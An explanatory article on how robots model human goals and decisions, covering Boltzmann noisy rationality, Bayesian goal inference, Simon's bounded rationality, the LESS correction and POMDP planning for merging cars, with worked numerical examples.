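# How robots model human intentions and decisions, and why they should not assume people act optimally

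## Why a robot needs a model of the person

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working among people, such as self-driving cars, robot arms on assembly lines and kitchen helpers. These robots have to anticipate what the people around them will do, and often also work out what those people want. They can't observe either directly, so they have to infer both from behaviour, using an assumption, called a *human model*, about how behaviour relates to the goals and beliefs behind it. The simplest human model is that people always choose the best available action, and much research examines what goes wrong when a robot relies on it.

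### Planning alone and planning around someone

For a robot putting clean dishes away in an empty kitchen, the *state* is a description of everything that matters to the task at one moment, such as where the arm and plates are and which cupboard doors are open. An *action* changes the state. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. It might give points for each plate on the shelf and a large penalty for a broken one. A *policy* specifies the action the robot takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Planning is the search for the policy that collects the most reward over the number of steps the robot looks ahead, called its *planning horizon*. When chance affects the outcome, as when a wet plate might slip, the robot maximises the reward it expects on average. Because nobody else is acting in the kitchen, a good model of physics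 covers most of what the robot needs to know.

Suppose somebody walks in to make tea and reaches for the cupboard that the robot arm is about to open. The arm's plan, excellent a second ago, is now a bad one. Anca Dragan's slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, express this change formally. A robot alone maximises U(π_R), the utility of its own policy, but when a person is present the utility also depends on her policy, π_H, so the robot maximises U(π_R, π_H). If the robot controlled both policies, it could compute the best pair. But as *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) puts it, the person "is not another actuator that the robot can control". The robot can only estimate her policy from what it sees and choose actions that do well on average across the possibilities.

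A simple approach is to treat the person as a moving obstacle. Clark (2017), in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, quotes Dragan's complaint that autonomous cars do this, putting pedestrians, human drivers, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags in one category. This makes the cars overly cautious. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) points out that a car that plans only to stay out of everyone's way may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Its model leaves out that drivers, unlike windblown bags, can react to the car, for example by braking when it starts to merge in front of them.

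### Predicting an action and inferring a goal

A ball's next position depends on its current position, its speed and the forces on it, but a person's next action also depends on things that no camera can record. Roboticists call these the person's *internal state* and write it θ (theta). It can be a goal, a preference, a belief or a driving style; Nikolaidis and colleagues also include a person's willingness to adapt to the robot's way of doing the job. To show why beliefs matter as well as goals, Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, use the example of someone who wants a burger, believes there is a burger joint down the street, and walks there. If the place closed last week, the walk still makes sense, but an observer who ignores beliefs will misread it.

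Ho and Griffiths distinguish two kinds of model. A *forward model* predicts a person's actions from their internal state. For example, someone who wants tea and thinks the kettle is full will probably switch it on. An *inverse model* infers the internal state from the action, so if we see someone switch the kettle on, we can infer that they probably want a hot drink. People reason about one another in this second way all the time, and psychologists call the ability *theory of mind*.

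A robot that only has to keep out of her way needs to predict what she will do, and it doesn't necessarily need θ for that. A record of what people usually do in this kitchen may be enough. Helping her is harder. If someone has moved the tea to another cupboard, the record of past reaches is useless, but a robot that has inferred she wants tea can still fetch it.

Dragan gives another reason for robots to infer what people want. People write robots' reward functions, and they are notoriously bad at specifying what a robot should do (she cites King Midas). She argues that a robot that works for somebody should be uncertain about its objective, treat that objective as part of the person's internal state, and use the person's behaviour as evidence about it. A mistaken model of the person can then lead the robot to pursue the wrong task as well as to collide with someone in front of a cupboard.

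### Interaction as a two-player game

Dragan's general formulation treats the robot and the person as players in a game, in the mathematical sense: each acts, and each one's result depends on what both do. The state x describes the world, the robot and the human. At every step the robot takes an action u_R and the person takes an action u_H, and each receives a reward:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

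r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the person

Each player wants the largest sum of these rewards over the whole task. Both actions appear in both functions, so neither side can evaluate its own options without some view of what the other will do. The parameters after the semicolon are hidden, and they are hidden in both directions. The person doesn't know θ_R any more than the robot knows θ_H, and she too has to guess what the machine is up to from the way it moves. The two reward functions may be identical, as when both players just want the kitchen tidy, or they may conflict, as when two cars head for the same gap. (How much a wrong human model costs turns out to depend heavily on which of these it is.)

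Solving the game means finding an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. To do this, the robot would assume that the person picks her best policy given the robot's, and would pick its own best policy given hers. Dragan gives three reasons not to model people this way.

The computation is intractable. If each player had only ten possible actions at each step, there would be 10^20 joint sequences of actions over ten steps, and real steering angles and arm positions vary continuously. Algorithms can skip most of these sequences, but neither player knows the other's θ, so a full solution must also cover what each believes about the other and how every action changes those beliefs.

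Even with unlimited computing power, the robot might not know which solution to use, because a game can have many equilibria. Dragan raises this problem for games in which the human and robot have different reward functions. Nikolaidis and colleagues state that most real-world problems have several equilibria even when the two share a reward function, and that without some means of signalling, there is no way to know which one the players will choose. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past, and they can do so if each steps to their left or each steps to their right. They can still end up shuffling from side to side because neither knows which way the other will step.

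Dragan's remaining objection is that solving games is a poor description of how people make day-to-day decisions. A woman reaching for a mug is not working out what the robot thinks she thinks. Behavioural economists have models that assume shallower reasoning, such as *level-k thinking*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* covers. A level-0 player follows a naive rule without considering the other players. A level-1 player chooses a *best response* to level-0 players, meaning the action that serves her best when she takes their behaviour as fixed. A level-2 player does the same against level-1 players, and so on. In one of Dragan's own substitutes for the full game, the person similarly takes the robot's plan as given and responds to it without trying to influence the robot.

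This last objection seems the hardest to engineer around. Faster computers help with intractable searches, and conventions such as keeping right help players settle on one equilibrium. But neither helps if the solution, even a perfect one, doesn't describe how the real person behaves.

### Simon and the limits of calculation

*Optimal play* means always choosing the action with the best achievable result, given full knowledge and unlimited computation. Economists built theories around a person much like this, whom they called economic man, long before roboticists did. Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon* describes him as a "lightning-quick calculator of costs and benefits". Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, spent much of his career arguing that no such person exists.

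In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed what the classical model of rational choice requires. The chooser must know every outcome each option can lead to, assign each outcome a definite value, and rank all the outcomes consistently, however different they are. In the usual version, the chooser must also know how probable each outcome is. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations, or even could, in situations of any complexity. He therefore proposed treating the chooser's own limits as part of the decision problem. An animal's options are limited by how fast it can run, and he argued that how fast it can think should be treated the same way. He later called this idea *bounded rationality*, which means pursuing goals with limited information, foresight, time and computation.

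Simon also described how a person with limited abilities might choose. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. To set the best possible acceptance price for each day, he would need almost complete information about the probability of every future offer. A real seller starts with a high price, adjusts it as offers come in, and takes the first offer that meets it. He raises the price when good offers are easy to find and lowers it when they are scarce. Simon called this *satisficing*, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping.

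Simon made the same point with chess. From the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, can be played in about 10^24 legal ways. Simon analyzed two such positions by looking for clearly good outcomes instead of the best one, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Exact calculation is out of reach even in chess, where the rules are few and everything is in plain view, so a robot has little reason to expect it from someone unloading a dishwasher.

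An observer who assumes people act optimally can easily mistake bounded rationality for carelessness. Suppose the house seller, who is pursuing his goal sensibly with what he has, sells for $16,000 on Tuesday, and on Wednesday a buyer turns up who would have paid $25,000. A seller with full knowledge would have waited, so the observer concludes that this one was in a hurry or didn't care much about money. Both conclusions are wrong, because the observer has misread a gap in the seller's knowledge as evidence of what he wanted.

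The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory may treat people *as if* they maximised utility without claiming that they actually calculate it. Many economists went on to treat bounded rationality as maximisation under extra constraints, including the time and effort of thinking. Simon objected that people generally don't know how much effort further thinking would take or how much they would gain from it, so they can't be optimising over it. Friedman's argument is reasonable for a robot that only predicts behaviour, because the mechanism hardly matters if the predictions are right. It is much weaker for a robot that infers goals. An as-if model can fit nearly any behaviour if its reward function is allowed to be strange enough, and the robot would then act to serve that strange reward function.

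### From utility to noise to bias

The theory that Simon attacked dates from 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a rational person maximises expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. If utility is simply money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theory appeals to engineers because a robot that has a person's utilities can derive predictions even for situations that nobody has observed.

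But the theory predicts that someone who values tea slightly more than coffee will choose tea every time, while real people offered the same choice twice may choose differently. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that treats choice as probabilistic. Every option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. An option with twice the strength of another is therefore twice as likely to be chosen, whatever else is available. If strength grows exponentially with value, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann model that roboticists commonly use. Ho and Griffiths note that interactive systems generally assume people are rational, "albeit with some allowance for stochasticity", and the same is true of many choice models in econometrics.

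With noise of this kind, people are still more likely to choose the better option, and mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. But from the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented people violating the conditions of expected utility theory in consistent directions. For instance, people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and an observer who watches them for longer will see more of the same error. Kahneman and Tversky built some of these patterns into a formal alternative, *prospect theory*, which has different rules for valuing outcomes and weighting probabilities.

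Theories of human decision-making became more accurate but less general. Ho and Griffiths describe the history as an alternation between general theories and theories that are correct only in some situations. The study of biases produced a long list of mistakes people make in particular situations, but it is hard to know which of them will apply in a new one. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen needs a model that is both accurate and general. According to Ho and Griffiths, engineers do ask cognitive scientists for the latest model of human behaviour in a form that they can plug into a controller, but no such model existed at the time of their review.

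### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

Whichever model of choice a robot uses, the step from an observed action back to a hidden θ usually goes through Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a *belief*, a probability for each internal state the person might have. It observes an action. It multiplies the probability of each internal state by how likely that action would be if the person really were in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In notation, with b for the old belief, b′ for the new one, and ∝ for "is proportional to":

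b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, θ)

Suppose the robot considers a person equally likely to want tea or coffee. People who want tea open the left-hand cupboard nine times in ten, and people who want coffee open it three times in ten. If the person opens the left-hand cupboard, the probability that she wants tea rises from 50% to 75%.

The last factor in the formula, P(u_H | x, θ), is the human model. If it assumes that the person acts optimally, any action that falls short of the best has probability zero. Suppose the tea is on the left and she absent-mindedly opens the cupboard on the right. The robot then multiplies its probability that she wants tea by zero, and nothing she does afterwards can raise it again.

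## Inferring a goal from observed actions

A robot can avoid that problem by using a human model that gives every action some chance of happening. One such model is the Boltzmann model, also called *Boltzmann rationality* or noisy rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely than worse ones. Its *rationality coefficient*, β (beta), sets how reliably the person picks better actions and has a large effect on what the robot concludes.

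### One walker, two exits

Suppose a robot is watching a woman cross a hall. Two exits are ahead of her, A on the left and B on the right. The robot needs to infer which one she is heading for so that it can keep out of her way.

The robot starts with a list of candidate goals, here just exits A and B. It can never infer a goal that isn't on the list. It also needs a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each goal before the person moves. It can give each exit 50% if it has no information about her, or give B a higher probability if most people leave by B at lunchtime.

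The robot then calculates the *action value*, Q, of each possible step under each goal. Q is the total reward expected from taking an action now and continuing well afterwards. In this example, each step subtracts one point from her reward. If she wants A, the trip takes four steps if she starts by going left, five if she goes straight ahead and six if she goes right, including that first step, so the values are −4, −5 and −6. If she wants B, the values are reversed.

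The Boltzmann model turns these values into probabilities. Dragan's slides give the rule, written here with s for the state and a for the person's action (x and u_H in the game notation):

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

In other words, the robot multiplies each value by β, takes the exponential, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1 and goal A, the three exponentials are 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0025, which gives these probabilities:

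| Step | Value if she wants A | Probability if she wants A | Value if she wants B | Probability if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −4 | 0.665 | −6 | 0.090 |
| Straight | −5 | 0.245 | −5 | 0.245 |
| Right | −6 | 0.090 | −4 | 0.665 |

She steps left, and the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule as before, b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | s, θ). This gives 0.5 × 0.665, or about 0.333, for A and 0.5 × 0.090, or 0.045, for B. After rescaling, the belief is 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, which becomes the prior for her next step. If the values differ by the same amounts next time, another step left raises A to 0.98, while a step right returns both goals to 0.5. A step straight ahead leaves the belief unchanged because it is equally likely under both goals.

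### What β does to the conclusion

The same step left can be weak evidence or near proof, depending on β.

| β | Probability of a step left if she wants A | Belief in A after one step left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1 |

When β = 0, the person chooses steps at random regardless of her goal, so the robot learns nothing about the goal by watching her. As β rises, she picks the better step more reliably, and the robot learns more from each step. When β is infinite, she always takes the best step, which is what a robot assumes if it treats people as optimal.

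Suppose she wants A but steps right to avoid a wet patch that the robot hasn't noticed. With β = 1, the robot's belief in A falls to 0.12, and two steps left bring it up to 0.88. If the robot instead assumes she acts optimally, the step right rules out A for good. Her next step left rules out B too, because an optimal person who wants B would never step left, so both goals now have probability zero. To rescale its belief, the robot would have to divide zero by zero, so the update is undefined. The update is also undefined if her first step is straight ahead, because that isn't the best step for either goal.

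A high but finite β is only a little safer. With β = 5, the stray step leaves the robot's belief in A at 0.00005. Two steps left would correct this, but a robot that has to move before seeing them will be nearly certain of the wrong exit when it acts. If β is too low, the robot learns too slowly. With β = 0.2, it needs to see five steps left before its belief in A reaches 0.88, but the whole trip takes only four steps.

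There is no universally right value, partly because β has no meaning apart from the units of Q. If the robot counts each step as two points and halves β, every probability stays the same, so a β of 1 in one study may describe a far more careful person than a β of 1 in another. Engineers often set it by hand, and Dragan's slides call it a "hacky hyperparameter". (A robot can also estimate β while it works, as a way of noticing that its human model is wrong.)

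The exponential form does have a justification beyond convenience. In Dragan's derivation, the robot assumes that the person falls short of the best achievable value by some average amount, ε, and assumes nothing else about her mistakes. Many probability distributions have that average shortfall. The robot picks the one with the highest *entropy*, which means the most spread-out one:

maximise H(P) subject to E[Q] = Q* − ε

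Here H is the entropy, E[Q] is the average value of her actions and Q* is the value of the best one. The solution is the Boltzmann model, and ε determines β. For the walker, β = 1 corresponds to losing an average of 0.42 of a step per choice, and β = 5 to losing 0.007. This is a good argument for using the model when a robot knows nothing about how people go wrong. But people's mistakes have patterns, such as those Kahneman and Tversky documented, and the argument is weaker when the robot's designers know about them, because a maximally spread-out distribution leaves them out.

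### From goals to reward weights

A person either reaches an exit or doesn't, but many preferences are about how to do a task. In one experiment in *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), people physically guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug and kept it away from a laptop in case of a spill. To learn from such a demonstration, the robot has to infer how much the person cares about protecting the laptop compared with moving the mug efficiently. The internal state θ is then a set of weights, one for each feature of the motion that might matter to the person.

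*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

Suppose the mug can travel by two routes. The direct route is 1 metre long and passes 0.1 metres from the laptop, while the detour is 1.4 metres long and passes 0.5 metres from it. Each metre of travel subtracts one point, and each metre of clearance adds w points. If she doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0), the detour scores 0.4 points less than the direct route, and with β = 1 she takes it 40% of the time. If she cares a lot (w = 6), the detour scores 2 points more and she takes it 88% of the time. A robot that starts with an even prior over these two weights and sees her take the detour should be 69% confident that she cares a lot. One demonstration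 is fairly weak evidence here, because a noisy person who didn't care might well have taken the same route.

The Boltzmann model now applies to a whole *trajectory*, the sequence of movements from start to finish. Dragan gives its probability as proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along the trajectory under the weights θ. There is no separate β because the scale of R has the same effect. The belief update is unchanged, but the computation is much harder. To turn exp(R) into a probability, the robot has to divide by a total over every trajectory the person could have chosen. A robot arm has infinitely many, so in practice the robot uses a sample. The weights also vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates for θ. Dragan's work on driving avoids this problem by grouping drivers into a few styles, and the car keeps a probability for each style.

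A car can't wait for another driver to finish a trajectory before deciding what she wants. Dragan's solution is to add up the probabilities of all the complete trajectories that begin with the part the robot has seen:

P(first part | θ) = ∫ P(whole trajectory | θ) d(the rest)

When θ is a goal, the robot can approximate this integral by *Laplace's method*, which estimates an integral from the region around its highest point, here the best way of finishing the trip. The evidence against a goal is then roughly the extra distance the person has added to her trip if she is going there. Suppose the walker started 10 metres from each exit. She has walked 3 metres and is now 7.5 metres from A and 9.5 metres from B. Her trip to A would be at least 10.5 metres, only half a metre more than necessary, but a trip to B would be at least 12.5 metres. If each metre takes away a point and β = 1, that difference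 of 2 points again gives A a probability of 0.88.

The robot can treat other kinds of human input as choices too. Dragan's slides apply the Boltzmann rule to several of them, each with a different set of options. If a person says which of two motions she prefers, the options are those two motions. If she pushes the arm while it is moving, she is choosing between the planned motion and the same motion with her push added. If she presses the stop button, she is choosing between stopping the robot and letting it continue. When stopping is worth 2 points more to her and β = 1, she presses the button 88% of the time. A press is therefore evidence about what she values, and the robot can update on it exactly as it does on a step towards an exit.

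This all assumes that the person is only trying to do the task. Dragan points out that people behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them, just as a gymnastics coach demonstrates a move differently from how she would perform it at the Olympics. In her example, two spots in a simple world have high reward. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, and the robot has trouble working out that the other is just as good. A teacher visits both, which is less efficient but makes the reward function clear. Formally, the expert maximises her reward, whereas the teacher maximises the probability that the robot infers the right θ, so the robot should use a different likelihood for each.

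### Where the idea came from

Cognitive scientists developed this kind of inference to explain how people understand one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that an observer has a model of how a roughly rational agent acts on its goals, and inverts that model to infer goals from actions. They later called this *inverse planning* and tested it in three experiments on how people judge the goals of a moving dot, reported in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

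Sixteen people took part in the first experiment, which used 99 animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap the alien could walk through. Each animation paused partway along the path, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

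The ratings depended on what the alien could have done as well as on what it did. When the wall was solid, people rated A and B about equally likely as the goal of an alien walking around it. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely for the same path, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the shortcut. The Boltzmann model reproduces this. If a shorter route is available, a detour has a low value for an alien that wants B, so the model treats the detour as unlikely under that goal and lowers the probability of B after observing it.

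In one of the other two experiments, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at some earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched complete trips and predicted which way the alien would go from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the kinds of goal they allowed, and with a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and the human judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

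| Assumption about the alien's goal | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal that never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

(The changing-goal model and the last-move rule don't naturally predict new paths, so the researchers had to extend both for the final column.)

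The correlations of 0.95 and above are high, but no single version of inverse planning did best throughout. People seem to consider different kinds of goal depending on the question. The last-move rule also did almost as well in the first experiment. It failed mainly where the alien's latest steps fitted both A and B but its earlier route favoured A. In some of those cases, A and B were about equally likely under the rule, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because they remembered that the alien had ignored the gap.

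In the first experiment, the model with one unchanging goal fitted the judgements best at β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted best at β = 2. A model that allows only one fixed goal can explain a change of direction only as noise, so it needs a low β. A robot with too short a list of goals will likewise mistake a real person's purposeful actions for noise. If she stops to post a letter on her way to the exit, and posting a letter isn't on the robot's list, her sensible route will look erratic.

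For robotics, the main limitation of these experiments is that the researchers drew the paths instead of recording people's movements. The correlations measure how closely the models match observers' opinions about those paths. This is evidence that people *interpret* behaviour roughly as the Boltzmann model would, at least in simple mazes where they have been told that the dot has a goal. Predicting people depends on whether they also *behave* as the model assumes, which these experiments did not test. The results are more directly useful for designing robots whose actions people can understand. Dragan describes a robot arm that exaggerates its reach to the right so that people watching can tell sooner which of two bottles it is going for.

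### A teammate that anticipates

Goal inference can be useful to a robot even when its model of the person is imperfect, as long as it improves the robot's choices. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested this with an online game in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They recruited 234 people and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error.

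Each participant worked with a virtual robot to visit five or six targets on a screen as quickly as possible. Either player could complete some targets alone, but others needed both players there at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The task is a two-player version of the travelling salesman problem, the classic puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of places. The best plan depends on who goes where, and the players had no way to discuss it.

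Each participant played with three robots. The *fixed* robot computed the best joint plan at the start and followed its own half, replanning only if the plan became unworkable. The *reactive* robot computed a new plan each time the person reached a target. The *predictive* robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot received the target they had clicked on. For the other half, it inferred the target from their avatar's movement, using Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann likelihood that makes movement towards a target more probable if the person is going there.

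Teams with the reactive robot finished each round 0.52 seconds faster than teams with the fixed robot. Compared with the reactive robot, a robot that inferred the person's target saved another 0.47 seconds, and one that was told the target saved 0.69. Participants also rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency, and they rated the robot that inferred their target another 0.91 points above the reactive one.

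These gains are more striking because the inferring robot was often wrong. Its best guess about the person's target was incorrect 27% of the time on average, and 41% of the time in the hardest layout. It also used the Boltzmann model only to infer the current target, and then planned as though the person would follow the best joint plan for the rest of the round. People didn't follow that plan, but the robot kept recomputing its own from wherever the two players had ended up, so a wrong prediction usually did little harm before the robot replaced it. Liu and colleagues offer this as one reason the unrealistic assumption worked so well.

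That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that assuming optimal behaviour will be acceptable in tasks where mistakes do little harm and the robot can quickly revise its plan. A wrong guess about a target on a screen causes a delay of less than a second, but at a motorway merge the robot may not have time to recompute.

The study is less informative about real human movement because participants only clicked on a target. Their avatar then followed a curve that the researchers had programmed, partly to make the inference sometimes fail. The researchers also chose layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, so the time savings may not be as large in other tasks. Still, the result supports the more modest claim that an imperfect guess about someone's goal, made early and corrected often, can be better than waiting to find out.

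### When similar options distort the inference

Whatever the value of β, the Boltzmann rule wrongly lowers the probability of one option when near-copies of another are added. Suppose a person can take two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, equally good and almost the same as the one already there, each of the four gets 0.25. The chance of going left has halved, even though the left-hand path hasn't changed and the person is still really choosing between left and right.

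The flaw arises because Luce's rule treats each option as separate from all the others, however similar some of them are. This causes little trouble in a choice between tea and coffee, but it is a serious problem for movement, where every path has endless slight variations and some regions of space have room for more of them than others. A path across open floor, for example, has many more similar alternatives than a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles.

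It distorts inference as well as prediction. In the walker example with β = 1, if the robot's software represents a step right as three almost identical steps with slightly different headings, a step left raises the robot's belief in A to 0.94 instead of 0.88. A step right raises its belief in B to only 0.79, although the two exits are mirror images of each other. The robot concludes too much from a movement with few similar alternatives, which Bobu and colleagues call over-learning, and too little from a movement with many, which they call under-learning.

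Their correction, LESS (short for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(trajectory | θ) ∝ exp(R) / (density of similar trajectories)

To compute the density, the robot compares the trajectory with all the others and adds up the similarities. Similarity is highest for trajectories with the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and decreases as their features differ more. If the three rightward steps count as identical, each has a density of three, so together they have the same weight as one step, and the walker's probabilities go back to what they were.

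Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, excluding 3 who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left-hand and a right-hand path around an obstacle, with a deliberately bad path through the obstacle as the attention check, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same picture with two extra paths on the right. From the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, though, the result doesn't rule out that the extra paths drew a few people to the right. Both models also missed a slight preference for one of the three right-hand paths, probably because people cared about something the models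 left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

In simulations, LESS helped a robot infer people's preferences when the simulated people chose according to LESS, but the Boltzmann model did better when they chose according to Boltzmann. This is to be expected, so the case for LESS rests largely on whether real people resemble the participants in that small online study.

The experiment with the robot arm and the coffee mug used real demonstrations from 12 people. Bobu and colleagues didn't know these people's true weights, so they couldn't check whether the robot had inferred them correctly, and measured consistency instead. The robot can only compare a demonstration with a sample of possible trajectories, so a different sample can lead to a different conclusion. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration when the sample contained 10, 30 or 100 trajectories.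 The advantage disappeared at 300 and 1,000, so more computing removes part of the problem, at least for this task.

When the researchers pooled the demonstrations from all 12 people, the result reversed and the Boltzmann model was the more consistent of the two. They attribute this to a few demonstrations in sparse regions, which dominate Boltzmann inference and lead it to the same answer whichever trajectories are in the sample. That answer could still be wrong because it rests on a few unusual demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues say they don't know which model was more accurate here. LESS also depends on the robot measuring similarity by the features that people notice. If the robot measures two paths as similar but one of them passes a window with a nice view, LESS will group them together even if the person considers them quite different.

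## Choosing actions when the person's intentions are uncertain

A robot with a belief about a person must still choose an action, and acting on the most likely θ can be a serious mistake. For example, an autonomous car is trying to move into the next lane, where a woman is driving slightly behind it. The car assigns an 80% probability to her being attentive and 20% to her being distracted. In this simplified example, an attentive driver always makes room for a merging car and a distracted one never does. Merging ahead of her is worth 10 points to the car if she makes room and −100 if she doesn't. Dropping back and merging behind her is worth 4 points in either case.

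If the car plans for the likeliest driver, it expects 10 points and merges ahead. If it weights each outcome by its belief, merging ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so it merges behind. It would have to be about 95% sure that she is attentive before merging ahead became the better choice. In general, the robot picks the plan u_R that maximises its expected reward:

Σ b(θ) · R_R(x, u_R, u_H(θ))

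The sum runs over every θ the robot considers possible, R_R is the robot's total reward, and u_H(θ) is what the human model predicts for a person with that internal state.

Planning this way makes the robot's caution depend on the stakes. If the bad outcome were only an angry honk, at −10 points, the car would merge ahead at the same 80% probability. But the calculation assumes the belief stays fixed, although the car will see more of the other driver before it commits, and its own movements affect how much it sees.

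### Counting what the robot will learn

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and the probability of each observation the agent might make. *Markov* means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For the merging car, the positions and speeds x are visible, θ is hidden, and the observations are the other driver's actions. According to *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), POMDPs suit driving because a car's sensors can measure much of the physical state accurately but give only indirect evidence of another driver's intentions or aggressiveness.

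Because the car can't see θ, its policy has to specify an action for each belief it might come to hold. The most reward it can expect from now on, V, satisfies this equation:

V(x, b) = max E[ r_R(x, u_R, u_H) + V(x′, b′) ]

The maximum is over the car's next action, and x′ and b′ are the situation and the car's belief after the driver responds. Since the formula includes b′, an action can be worth taking for what the car will learn from it, even if it brings no direct reward.

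The car could also drift a little towards her lane and watch what she does. Suppose an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time when the car does this, and a distracted driver, who might slow for some other reason, does so 10% of the time.

| Her reaction | Chance | Belief that she is attentive | Best next move | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 74% | 97% | Merge ahead | 7.0 |
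| Keeps her speed | 26% | 31% | Merge behind | 4.0 |

The nudge raises the car's expected score from 4 points to 6.2, so it is worthwhile if the added time, discomfort and risk take away less than about 2.2 points. Programmers don't need to add a separate reward for learning about the driver, because the equation already includes the benefit of that information.

Robots can plan like this in practice in small tasks. Nikolaidis and colleagues treat a person's willingness to adapt as the hidden variable in a *mixed-observability* process, a POMDP that saves computation by separating the visible and hidden parts of the state. In one task, a person uses a joystick to steer an assistive arm towards the left of two bottles, while the robot has reason to prefer the right one. The arm starts by moving straight ahead, without committing to either. If the person keeps pushing left, the robot infers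 that they won't adapt and goes left. If they start to follow the arm, it guides them to the right-hand bottle.

In the experiment, teams with this robot performed better than teams with a robot that always deferred, because many people did adapt. People trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that always went to its own preferred bottle scored highest on performance, but people trusted it less. Its top score was guaranteed, because good performance was defined as reaching that bottle.

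In driving and manipulation, the full calculation is infeasible because the possible sequences of actions multiply as they do in the two-player game. Dragan adds that people create a further complication, because the car has to solve the driver's planning problem as well as its own to predict what the driver will do in any one sequence.

Robots that assist people have therefore used shortcuts. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes planners that use either the most likely θ or the whole current belief, and update that belief after each observation. These planners learn from what they observe, but they don't choose actions in order to learn. If the merging car used one, it would calculate as though its belief would stay at 80% whatever it did, so it would count the drawbacks of a nudge but not the value of the information gained.

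### The other driver as an obstacle or a follower

The car also needs a model of how the other driver responds to its actions so that it can estimate how useful a nudge would be. The moving-obstacle model leaves out this response, so a car using it generally waits for her to pass at a merge.

In a study published earlier the same year, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the driver as someone who best-responds to the car's plan, and had the car choose that plan with her response in mind:

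u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over her actions u_H

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over the car's plans u_R

Argmax means the choice that gives the largest value. The two players no longer have to reason endlessly about each other's reasoning, which made the full game so hard to solve. The car leads and the driver follows, so *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* calls the model a leader–follower game. After each step, the car observes what the driver actually did and plans again.

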